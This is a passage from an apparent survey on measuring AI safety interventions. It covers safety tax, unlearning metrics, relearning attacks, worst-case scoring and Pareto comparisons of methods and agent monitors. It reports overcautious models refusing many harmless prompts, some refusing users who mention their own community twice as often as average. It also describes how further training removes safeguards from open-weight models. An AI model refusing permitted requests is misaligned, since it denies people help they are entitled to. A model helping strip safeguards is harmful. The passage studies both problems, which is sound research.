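| Before it learned to reason | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After it learned to reason | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| With DirectRefusal training | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| With SafeChain training | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal training nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at these tests than it was before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the scores less but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Another model, LIMO32B, was worse on both measures after SafeChain training. Its science score fell from 49.49% to 41.41%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

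Newer methods avoid most of this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead remove the part of each safety update that conflicts with reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter model, their method raised the average safety score from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%.

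But the same paper reports a large increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The original model refused 4.7% of them across three tests, and the model trained with SAVeR² refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless prompts lowered this to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. The headline results appear to come from the version that refuses 47.7%, since its safety scores match them exactly. Someone who looked only at reasoning and knowledge tests would conclude that the safety training had done almost no damage.

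### Refusals of harmless requests

Tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 safe prompts written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran both and two other test sets on 21 open models. On OR-Bench, individual models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts.

How often a model refuses harmless prompts depends heavily on the test. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of them on OR-Bench, 4.22% on XSTest and 2.80% on BOLD, a collection of ordinary prompts about different groups of people. The prompts in OR-Bench and XSTest are difficult by design, and none of these rates estimates how many real requests a deployed model would refuse. They are more useful for comparing versions of one model on the same test.

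A high refusal rate is also poor evidence of safety. Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers (r = −0.03). Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.80% and 0.16%. But the models differ in many ways besides the strength of their safety training, so there may still be a trade-off between the two rates when a developer strengthens one model's training.

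Testing a biological safeguard with general prompts about sensitive topics shows little about how it affects the users most affected. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set describe the same task for different proteins, for example a harmless human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

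Weidener and colleagues then subtract each model's refusal rate on the harmless requests from its rate on the riskiest ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest overall refusal rate. The measure treats refusing the riskiest requests as correct, even though those requests describe legitimate research, so it rewards some refusals that a biologist would count as collateral damage. Counting refusals also misses the roughly 16% of all responses that addressed the task but left out something substantial.

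An average refusal rate can hide higher rates on prompts about particular groups, just as an average MMLU score can hide a drop in virology. On harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a test set about hate speech, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. People often write about their own communities, so a developer who checks only the overall rate could approve a setting that refuses some users about twice as often as average.

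## Measuring the risk that remains

A model can do badly on a hazard test because it has lost the hazardous knowledge, because it still has the knowledge but withholds it, or because it is too damaged to answer multiple-choice questions at all. Even an accurate test of knowledge measures harm only indirectly, because harm also depends on which facts a person needs and where else they could find them.

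### Why a low score can mislead

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in place, and some unlearning methods may too, only stopping it from reaching the output. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) unlearned 100 of an image-recognition network's 1,000 categories. Several of the resulting networks had accuracy close to that of a network retrained without those categories. But every unlearned network's internal representations were still closer to the original network's than to the retrained network's. Kim and colleagues suspect the methods mostly changed the final layer.

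In language models, measured risk also depends on the format of the question. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, point out that a model can choose the wrong letter on a WMDP question and still reveal the hazardous fact in its explanation. After unlearning with NPO, Zephyr-7B scored 26% on the biology questions and its free-form answers were gibberish, so it leaked nothing but was also of little use to anyone asking about biology.

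A score well below chance is a warning sign, because the model may still be able to identify the right answers and be consistently avoiding them. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method lowered a model's score on economics questions to 14.2%, although guessing would earn 25%. A score that low could also mean that the model often failed to give a valid answer, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

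A model can also score above chance without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest answer earns 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Under the guessing model from the background section, 46% corresponds to knowing (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 28% of the answers, yet this rule requires no biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also built a version with 1,076 questions that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options. A model that lacked only the knowledge could still use such shortcuts on the full test, so a score very close to 25% there may mean that unlearning has also disrupted how the model answers questions.

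### Testing the metrics

To test 12 unlearning metrics, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 copies of a small Llama model on a set of facts about invented authors, presented in varied forms such as biographies and reworded questions, and another 30 on similar text without those facts. They measured each metric's faithfulness as its AUC for telling the two groups apart.

They then checked whether a reassuring score survives two stress tests, using a pool of roughly 400 unlearned models. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. It adds no knowledge, so if a model's score for the forgotten facts jumps afterwards, the earlier low score was misleading. Relearning trains the model on the forget set again. Even an ignorant model learns something from that, so Dorna and colleagues compared the unlearned model with one that had never seen the forget set:

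relearning robustness = rise in the never-exposed model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, capped at 1

If the two scores rise by 0.2 and 0.4, robustness is 0.5. In this example, the unlearned model recovered twice as fast, which suggests that it still had some of the knowledge when it appeared, by the metric, to have forgotten it.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantisation | Robustness to relearning |
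|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of reworded answers | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership inference from loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

ROUGE, a common metric in this field, counts how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Its faithfulness of 0.79 means that about one comparison in five ranks an ignorant model above a knowledgeable one. In Singh and colleagues' example of why this happens, the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", and an answer naming Marseille scores 0.83 while "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17. Quantisation rarely changed ROUGE's results, but relearning often did.

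Extraction Strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given to complete the rest, did best overall, though no metric was best in all three columns. Membership inference, which made up a third of the final score in the SemEval contest, separated the two groups of models well, but quantisation easily disrupted it.

These results come from a 1-billion-parameter model and facts about fictional people. WMDP accuracy was not among the 12 metrics, so its faithfulness and robustness remain unknown.

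### Recovery by further training

Further training can also test a particular unlearned model. Singh and colleagues unlearned facts about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials, from a model with 3 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the model could answer 76% of the questions about these events. They then trained the unlearned model further on either unrelated facts or the retain set, which covered neighbouring topics. Neither contained the forgotten answers.

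| Method | Correct after unlearning, % | After training on unrelated facts, % | After training on neighbouring topics, % | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 51 | 53 | 0.22 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 40 | 51 | 0.36 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 23 | 0.48 |

GradDiff and KL-Div seemed to remove almost everything, but most of the knowledge returned. RMU looked worse at first but held up much better. With twice as many unlearning steps, Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, stayed at 3% after either kind of further training, and quantisation recovered nothing. Even when they retrained the standard JensUn model on the answers for two of the five events, it recovered only 9 of 60 answers about the other three.

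Hazardous knowledge has been harder to keep out of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), attackers can consistently undo the best safeguards added after training within dozens of steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text.

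They also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' hazard scores did not change, but circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working. Someone who adapts a model for an innocent purpose could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident.

Researchers now dispute how much filtering helps. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes how researchers, using few resources, reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance in the unfiltered one by changing its parameterisation, the form in which its weights express the same calculations. The unfiltered model had learned the hazardous material, so slow relearning can't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) reports that filtering a subject and actively suppressing it during the original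 training makes it harder to relearn than filtering alone. That result also depends on testing the model with further training, so the same objection may apply.

A recovery test shows only how much capability particular attempts recovered. Other attempts might recover more, so evaluators should report the amount of training with the result and treat the recovered score as a minimum.

### Scoring the worst case

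Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, define remaining knowledge as the most that any recovery method in a given family can obtain:

remaining knowledge = max over methods a of (average recovery across questions using a)

The developer aims to minimise this quantity while keeping usefulness above a chosen minimum. Yu and colleagues note that nobody can optimise it directly, because the best recovery method is unknown. In practice, an evaluator makes a set of realistic recovery attempts and reports the worst result.

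Someone looking for hazardous help can reword a request many times and needs only one good answer, so an average over attempts understates what they can get. Most legitimate users ask once and care about the typical answer, so capability scores are usually averages. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adds that rewording a harmless question can lead a model to give a different but equally valid answer, which a worst-case score could count as a failure.

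How people can realistically try to get around a safety intervention depends on how the model is released. People who use a model through a company's service can reword their questions, but people who download its weights can also retrain it. The same model may therefore carry more remaining risk as a download than as a service.

The measured risk also depends on how attempts are combined. Suppose a test asks two questions in two wordings, and each wording recovers the answer to a different question. Yu and colleagues' definition gives 50%, because no single wording recovers more than half the answers. Singh and colleagues count a question as remembered if any wording works, which gives 100%. Their rule is more cautious and suits an attacker who can recognise a right answer, but an attacker who can't may have several conflicting answers and no way to choose between them.

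Repeating the same question can also produce a leak, because deployed models usually choose their words partly at random. If each attempt independently has probability p of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of k attempts reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 128 independent attempts is 72%. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on the same questions about invented authors that Dorna and colleagues used. For a model unlearned with NPO, average leakage rose from 0.206 with one attempt to 0.745 with 128.

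But a model that had never trained on those authors went from 0.169 to 0.622. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also describes never-exposed models that give many correct answers on this test, much as the freshly trained model did on the SemEval documents. Many of the questions also need only a yes or no, as Singh and colleagues point out. A fairer calculation counts only leakage above the never-exposed model. The original model's leakage was 0.288 with one attempt and 0.886 with 128, so the share of its excess that NPO removed was

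- With one attempt: (0.288 − 0.206) / (0.288 − 0.169) = 69%
- With 128 attempts: (0.886 − 0.745) / (0.886 − 0.622) = 53%

On this measure NPO is less effective than the single-attempt result suggests, but far from useless.

Guessing can inflate worst-case scores on multiple-choice tests. A model that guessed independently on each of ten wordings of a four-choice question would get at least one right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10), so the 25% chance level no longer applies. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for specific names, dates and places, which are hard to guess.

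### How worst-case scores move the front

Worst-case scoring raises the remaining risk of some methods more than others, so it can change which methods are on the Pareto front. Singh and colleagues also tested unlearning on facts about ten famous people, scoring the answers both on the original questions and on the worst case over nine rewordings.

| Method | Forgotten facts, original questions, % | Forgotten facts, worst case, % | Retained facts, average, % | Win rate |
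|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 22.1 | 40.4 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 24.4 | 50.4 | 38.0 | 0.48 |
| DPO | 28.2 | 42.0 | 24.4 | 0.20 |

NPO dominates DPO when forgetting is scored on the original questions, because it forgets more, retains more and produces better text. Under the worst-case score, DPO forgets more, so neither method dominates the other. GradDiff dominates DPO under both scores, so DPO is on the Pareto front only if GradDiff is unavailable.

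Worst-case scoring can also remove a method from the front. In the relearning experiment, KL-Div and RMU don't dominate each other before further training, judging by forgotten facts and win rate. After training on unrelated facts, RMU dominates KL-Div, with 14% against 40% of the facts recovered and a slightly higher win rate. (RMU scored only 49.6% on MMLU, against 58.1% for KL-Div, so KL-Div would stay on the front if MMLU counted too.)

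The number of attempts can have the same effect. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that with one attempt, a method called LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO (0.049 against 0.109) and also retained more. With 128 attempts, LoUK leaked more (0.602 against 0.552), so it was no longer better on both measures. Both 128-attempt figures are below the never-exposed model's 0.622, so this reversal may have little to do with remembered facts.

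An analyst should apply the same set of attempts to every method before drawing the Pareto front, because testing a new method with ordinary questions and existing ones with determined attacks would favour the new method.

### From test score to harm

Even a reliable worst-case score does not measure harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe capabilities as indicators of risk rather than measures of it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses the standard safety-engineering breakdown of risk into the likelihood of a failure and the severity of its consequences, neither of which can be read from a percentage of correct answers.

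Suppose a harmful project has four steps at which people usually fail, and a hazard test gives every question equal weight, including questions about history and terminology that are irrelevant to those steps. Suppose also that mild unlearning removes mostly this background knowledge, while strong unlearning also removes the knowledge needed for the four steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting adequate help with all four is the chance for one step raised to the fourth power.

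| Test score | Chance of adequate help with each key step | Chance of adequate help with all four |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 98% | 92% |
| 50% | 97% | 89% |
| 30% | 40% | 3% |

The fall in the score from 70% to 50% removes about 4% of the original risk, and the fall from 50% to 30% removes about 93%. A developer who assumed that harm was proportional to the score would conclude that both falls removed the same amount of risk.

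Different assumptions reverse the pattern. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the chance of adequate help with each one equals the test score. The chance of completing all ten is then 0.7^10 = 2.8% at a score of 70% and 0.5^10 = 0.1% at a score of 50%. The first fall, from 70% to 50%, now removes about 97% of the risk. Developers therefore need evidence about what the test questions cover and where real projects fail before they can say how much a fall of 20 points reduces risk.

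One way to get that evidence is to ask specialists. In a pilot study, Murray and colleagues gave experts information from Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and asked them to estimate probabilities for use in a risk model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a fuller procedure. Analysts first model an attack without AI and choose the most relevant benchmark for each factor in the model, such as a coding test for writing malware. They then estimate how much AI at each level of performance on that benchmark would change the factor. Their selection rules exclude most available tests. Multiple-choice tests are excluded because answering questions is too unlike carrying out an attack, so WMDP, which is multiple-choice, would not qualify.

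The procedure assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities. To estimate the effect of a safeguard, an analyst could run the procedure twice, once with the original model's benchmark results and once with the worst results obtained after the intervention. The estimate would still depend heavily on expert judgment, but the analyst would state the assumptions that a raw test score leaves out.

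### Risk compared with the alternatives

Removing a capability from one model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the increase in risk over what existing tools make possible. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when given a document that contained the answer. But if an ordinary search finds such a document, a person could read it without the model.

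Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with other models, including three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company emphasized marginal risk more than in its earlier releases because it could do little about misuse once people had the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably.

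Suppose strong unlearning lowers a model's chance of giving adequate help from 89% to 3%, but a freely available model offers an 85% chance. For someone who can switch to that model, the unlearning lowers the chance of getting adequate help by only four percentage points.

- If every would-be attacker switches to the other model, the chance falls from 89% to 85%, a reduction of 4 points.
- If half switch and half persist with the unlearned model, it falls to 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 3% = 44%, a reduction of 45 points.

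The benefit of a safety intervention depends on how readily people switch to rival models, which a benchmark can't measure. Comparisons between models must also use equally strong tests. A developer that compares its own model's worst-case score with a rival's ordinary score will overstate its model's marginal risk, and one that does the reverse will understate it.

Marginal risk is an incomplete measure on its own. If several developers each offer a dangerous capability, each can argue that withholding it would change little, even though the risk would fall substantially if they all withheld it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that copying cheap, widely available capabilities adds little risk, but warns that comparing a model with existing ones at release does not show how much harm could follow. Later training may weaken the model's safeguards, and better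 reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can bypass those safeguards. The framework reserves the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones.

The baseline also rises with each release. If ten successive models each add 2 points to the chance of adequate help, the total increase is 20 points, but each comparison shows only 2. Also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI, would show the whole increase.

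## Comparing methods by their Pareto fronts

Testing each method at a single setting can make a weak method look competitive. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that watch an AI agent work and can stop it before a harmful action. They measured how many unsafe runs each monitor failed to stop in time and how many safe runs it left alone. They trained the lenient version of their own monitor, also called StepSafe, with a larger reward for correctly letting the agent continue.

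| Monitor | Unsafe runs missed, % | Safe runs left alone, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0 | 80.9 |
| StepGuard | 32.7 | 78.5 |
| StepSafe, default | 27.6 | 80.0 |
| StepSafe, lenient | 32.4 | 84.3 |

Llama Guard 3 is not on this table's Pareto front because the lenient version of StepSafe beats it on both measures. Without that version, Llama Guard 3 would be on the front because, although it missed almost half of the unsafe runs, it flagged slightly fewer safe runs than the default StepSafe did.

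### Sweeping each method's settings

A fairer comparison takes four steps:

1. Run each method at a range of strengths, from settings that barely change the model to settings that reach the target.
2. Score every resulting model on the same tests and plot all the results.
3. Remove the dominated points, which leaves each method's front.
4. Compare the fronts.

In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) compared seven unlearning methods by their Pareto fronts on eight benchmarks. They tried about 2,400 settings, using roughly 2,000 H100 GPU-hours. For each method, they started with published settings and widened the range until the runs covered both extremes of the trade-off. They then added values in between wherever a small change in a setting changed the results sharply.

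On each benchmark, all methods used the same model, data, training length and random seed. Using the same data matters because, as Liu and colleagues argue, a better choice of forget and retain data can move a method's whole front outward. If two methods used different data, an analyst couldn't tell whether the method or the data caused the difference between their fronts.

Tuning effort has to be comparable too, because an extra run can improve a method's front but never worsen it. If 5% of each method's possible settings give an excellent result, the chance of finding at least one in n random tries is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 37% for 9 tries and 75% for 27. A method with three times as many runs would often look better for that reason alone.

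One remedy is to give every method the same number of runs. Shkabrii and colleagues did this on one benchmark, with nine runs per method. They tested most methods at three learning rates combined with three values of one other setting, and tested gradient ascent, which has no other setting, at nine learning rates. Equal numbers can put complicated methods at a disadvantage, because nine runs cover one setting thoroughly but four settings hardly at all. On the other benchmarks, the researchers aimed for equal coverage instead, and some methods had more settings to search. Either approach is defensible if the analyst reports the number of runs.

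A front also keeps each method's luckiest runs, especially if the same test questions are used to select the runs and to score them.

### Fronts that cross

If one method's front lies wholly above another's, every point on the lower front is dominated by a point on the upper one. The upper method is then the better choice for anyone who cares only about the plotted measures, however they weigh them. Hwang and Lim (2025), in *Controllable Machine Unlearning via Gradient Pivoting*, report such a result for image classifiers. At any given accuracy on the retained classes, their method forgot more than training on a weighted sum of the forgetting and retention losses. Their result covers only the measures, model, data and range of settings they tested.

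When fronts cross, neither method is better overall. Suppose method X produced the invented operating points A, B and D from the background section, and method Y produced two others, E and F. E scores 30% on WMDP biology and 52% on MMLU, and F scores 50% and 54%.

| Highest acceptable WMDP biology score | Best MMLU score with X | Best MMLU score with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% (B) | 54% (F) |
| 40% | 56% (B) | 52% (E) |
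| 35% | 40% (D) | 52% (E) |
| 27% | 40% (D) | None |

Method X is better if a WMDP biology score of 40% is acceptable, method Y is better for limits from 30% to just under 40%, and only X can reach 27%. The developer in the background section, who required at most 35% on WMDP biology and at least 50% on MMLU, could release model E but none of X's models.

The table has no setting for X between B and D, so more runs would help there. A setting on the straight line between them would score about 50% on MMLU at a WMDP score of 35%, which would reduce Y's lead there from 12 points to about 2. But the trade-off may not follow a straight line, so the analyst should train a model with X at a setting in that gap before concluding that Y is better.

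### Useless points on the front

Being on the Pareto front doesn't make a model acceptable. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) compares nine ways of removing facts about invented authors from GPT-2 Medium, a small language model. The paper's own method, GraphSU, finds other training examples that could help the model reconstruct a forgotten fact and unlearns those too, but less strongly. The paper measures leakage as the share of test prompts that drew a reply very close to the forgotten answer, and damage by perplexity on retained answers. One divided by the perplexity is the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word).

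Four methods were on the front when the task was to remove whole answers:

| Method | Leakage, % | Retain perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.88 | 1.24 | 81% |
| SELU | 92.88 | 1.29 | 78% |
| GraphSU | 46.83 | 3.27 | 31% |
| GRU | 38.13 | 79.11 | 1% |

DPO is on the front because it has the lowest perplexity, although its model leaked almost everything. Elsewhere the paper reports 91.25% leakage before unlearning, so DPO and SELU seem to have removed nothing. GRU is on the front because it has the lowest leakage, but its perplexity of 79 indicates a broken model, which may leak less simply because it answers everything badly.

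To exclude such models, Khan and colleagues chose the method with the lowest leakage among those with a perplexity of at most 10. They call this limit an operational guardrail, not a universal cut-off, and they also published the front without it so readers can try other limits. The exact limit hardly matters for this task, since any value from 3.27 to just under 79.11 selects GraphSU. A limit of 3 would select SELU, and a limit of 80 would select GRU.

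A perplexity limit of 10 is still lenient, because it allows a model that typically gives the correct token a probability of only 10%. The limit also applies to an average, so one variant of GraphSU passed with an average perplexity of 9.95 even though its perplexity on material close to the forgotten facts was 11.54.

Perplexity may also miss damage to a model's answers. Word overlap with the correct answers on retained questions was 72.6% before unlearning and 42.4% after GraphSU, though these figures come from separate experiments that may not be fully comparable.

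GraphSU's advantage also depends on the test prompts. On the original prompts, it leaked 46.8%, against 93.3% for a version that unlearned only the forget set. Khan and colleagues had another model write new prompts without seeing the original ones. On these, by the same measure, GraphSU leaked 93.5% and the other version 96.2%. With other ways of detecting leaks, the gap on the new prompts was 12 to 14 points, so GraphSU still helped, but much less than the front suggests. Khan and colleagues did not run this test on the other methods, so the front for the new prompts is unknown.

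Each method also has only one point per task, from one training run. Another setting of GRU might have kept most of the reduction in leakage with far less damage, but only a sweep over settings could show this.

### More measures, fewer eliminations

Adding a measure can mean that a method is no longer dominated, as in the comparison of SCRUB and LLMU. In another of Khan and colleagues' tasks, the model had to forget one part of an answer and keep the rest. GraphSU dominated a method called NPO-TR on leakage (81.67% against 95.13%) and perplexity (1.91 against 10.75). But NPO-TR scored slightly higher on reproducing the part of the answer that was safe to keep (64.97 against 61.31), so GraphSU no longer dominates it when that measure is included.

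This happens even when the scores are pure noise. Suppose ten methods have random, unrelated scores on two measures, and an analyst ranks them by the first. The method in place k is on the front only if it beats all k − 1 methods above it on the second measure, which has probability 1/k. The expected number on the front is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.9

The expected number of methods on the front is 5.1 with three measures and 6.9 with four. Real measures of safety and capability usually conflict, which leaves even more methods on the front, as with the six SemEval teams.

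Analysts should therefore choose a few measures before they see the results, and treat a difference as a tie if it is smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

### Matching on one measure

A simple way to compare two methods is to find settings where they are equal on one measure, then compare them on the other. StepSafe's two versions let us compare it with StepGuard this way, holding either measure equal.

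- The lenient StepSafe missed about as many unsafe runs as StepGuard, 32.4% against 32.7%. It wrongly flagged 15.7% of safe runs, and StepGuard flagged 21.5%.
- The default StepSafe left about as many safe runs alone as StepGuard, 80.0% against 78.5%. It missed 27.6% of unsafe runs, and StepGuard missed 32.7%.

Both versions of StepSafe dominate StepGuard, so StepSafe is the better monitor even without matching, but matching shows how much better. The matches are close enough to be useful. Across three training runs of the default version, the share of safe runs left alone had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the 1.5-point mismatch is less than two standard deviations. The difference of about five points in missed unsafe runs is much larger than that measure's standard deviation of 0.6 points. But the comparison includes only one operating point for StepGuard, and a stricter or more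 lenient version might compare differently.

If the fronts cross, the better method depends on the level at which the analyst matches the methods. Matching X and Y at a WMDP score of 40% favours X, and matching them at 35% favours Y. An analyst should match at the level the developer needs, or at several levels if readers have different needs.

### Mixing weights to create a match

Often no two runs happen to match. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, create a match by mixing each unlearned model with the original:

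mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the unlearned one. For example, if a weight was 0.50 before unlearning and 0.40 after, α = 0.6 gives 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.44. Wang and colleagues look for the largest α at which the mixed model keeps a chosen share of its original score on retained data. They then compare how much knowledge of the forget set remains in each mixed model.

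They developed the method for comparisons like gradient ascent (GA) versus NPO. GA removed more of the forget set and NPO kept more of everything else, so neither dominated the other. The table shows extraction strength after mixing for Llama-2-7B when the model is meant to forget 5% of the invented authors. KL is GA with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data.

| Model | Retained data (higher is better) | Forget set (lower is better) |
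|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.828 | 0.774 |
| GA | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| NPO | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| KL | 0.721 | 0.095 |

Before mixing, GA had forgotten almost all of the forget set, but also almost everything else. Mixing restored its performance on the retained data but also brought back most of the forget set. NPO and KL kept most of their forgetting after mixing. KL did slightly better than NPO, and the comparison is fair because both kept 87% of the original retention score. GA kept 94%, so part of its worse forgetting may come from being compared at a higher retention score.

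The ranking also varies across experiments. Wang and colleagues tested two models, each with three sizes of forget set. After mixing, NPO had forgotten more than GA in three of the six cases and less in the other three. On reworded versions of the forget set, NPO had forgotten more in five of the six.

Developers could instead retune the methods until their retention scores match, but Wang and colleagues found that small changes in the settings had large effects. Even intensive tuning often failed to restore enough of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Mixing needs no further training and works the same way for every method.

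This approach assumes that both scores change smoothly and in a consistent direction as α rises. Wang and colleagues checked this for four methods on two models and found that it broadly held. The approach also assumes that models with the same retention score are equally good at the things people care about, but two models that remember the same share of author facts could still differ greatly in virology.

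Comparing methods after mixing ranks each method combined with mixing, rather than the method alone. The mixed model contains some of the original weights, which hold the knowledge the method was meant to remove, and a gentler setting of the same method might forget more at the same level of retention. The comparison therefore can't replace a sweep of each method's settings if the developer plans to deploy an unmixed model.

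### The area under a front

Researchers often reduce a front to one number, its hypervolume, which is the size of the region that its points dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. With two measures, the hypervolume is an area. Shkabrii and colleagues first put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1. For WMDP and MMLU, forgetting is the share of the above-chance WMDP score that the model loses, and utility is the share of the above-chance MMLU score that it keeps, with both capped at 1. For example, their method, PINT, lowered Llama-3-70B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and its MMLU score from 75.2% to 75.0%. That gives a forgetting score of 25.4 / 28.0 = 0.91 and a utility score of 50.0 / 50.2 = 0.996. A single point dominates a rectangle, so the hypervolume here is 0.91 × 0.996 = 0.90.

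Several points together dominate a staircase-shaped region. The invented model scored 65% on WMDP biology and 60% on MMLU before unlearning. On the new scale, X's points are A (0.175, 0.971), B (0.625, 0.886) and D (0.95, 0.429), and Y's are F (0.375, 0.829) and E (0.875, 0.771).

- X: 0.175 × 0.971 + 0.45 × 0.886 + 0.325 × 0.429 = 0.71
- Y: 0.375 × 0.829 + 0.5 × 0.771 = 0.70

X has a slightly larger area than Y, but the developer with the 35% and 50% limits could release only a model made with Y. Almost 90% of X's area comes from levels of forgetting that this developer would reject. Moving the reference point excludes some or all of those levels from the area.

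| Reference point | Area for X | Area for Y |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP 65%, MMLU 25% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| WMDP 45%, MMLU 42.5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| WMDP 35%, MMLU 50% | 0 | 0.007 |

Hwang and Lim set their reference point at zero on all four measures, two of which are accuracies. A classifier that guesses among ten classes would be right about 10% of the time, so their hypervolumes include some credit for guessing. They also show that the method with the larger hypervolume doesn't always produce the best single model. On one image dataset, gradient ascent produced a model closer to the retrained ideal than random labelling did, but random labelling had the larger hypervolume (82.6 against 79.9). A method's hypervolume is larger when it offers a wide range of good settings, but that range is of little use to someone who will deploy one model.

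In Shkabrii and colleagues' comparison, PINT's area averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90. They measure the area from a reference point that combines the original model's level of forgetting with zero utility, or chance level for MMLU, so settings too weak or too damaging to deploy still add to the area. Suppose one method loses no utility but reaches at most 90% of the target forgetting, while another reaches the target but always loses 10% of utility. Both have an area of 0.90, but only the second is useful to a developer who must reach the target.

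Comparing methods' utility at the required level of forgetting is often more informative. One benchmark tests whether a model still carries traces of random noise that researchers added to some of its training examples. PINT made the traces undetectable and kept 91% of the model's utility, while the next-best method kept 63%. Utility here is the original perplexity divided by the new one, so perplexity rose by about 10% with PINT and 59% with the other method.

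Rescaling the scores also affects how the methods seem to compare. On the benchmark about invented authors, NPO and another method, UNDIAL, scored above the original model on utility because they had trained on answers that were also in the utility test. Capping utility at 1 removed that advantage from the areas. But one of the paper's charts rescales the areas on each benchmark so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Areas of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 would appear there as 1, 0.5 and 0.

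Changing the measure of forgetting can change the fronts substantially. Shkabrii and colleagues first measured forgetting on a benchmark of BBC news articles by asking questions about the articles' content. Every method lost at least a third of its utility before it matched a model that had never trained on those articles. They then scored the same runs on word-for-word reproduction of the articles. On that measure, PINT matched the never-trained model while keeping 91% of its utility, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU.

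## Weighted sums and other single scores

Choosing one model from a Pareto front means deciding how much capability a given reduction in risk is worth. A single score puts that decision into a formula, which then ranks every model. The simplest formula is a weighted sum of forgetting (F) and retained capability (U), like the average that decided the SemEval contest:

S = w × F + (1 − w) × U

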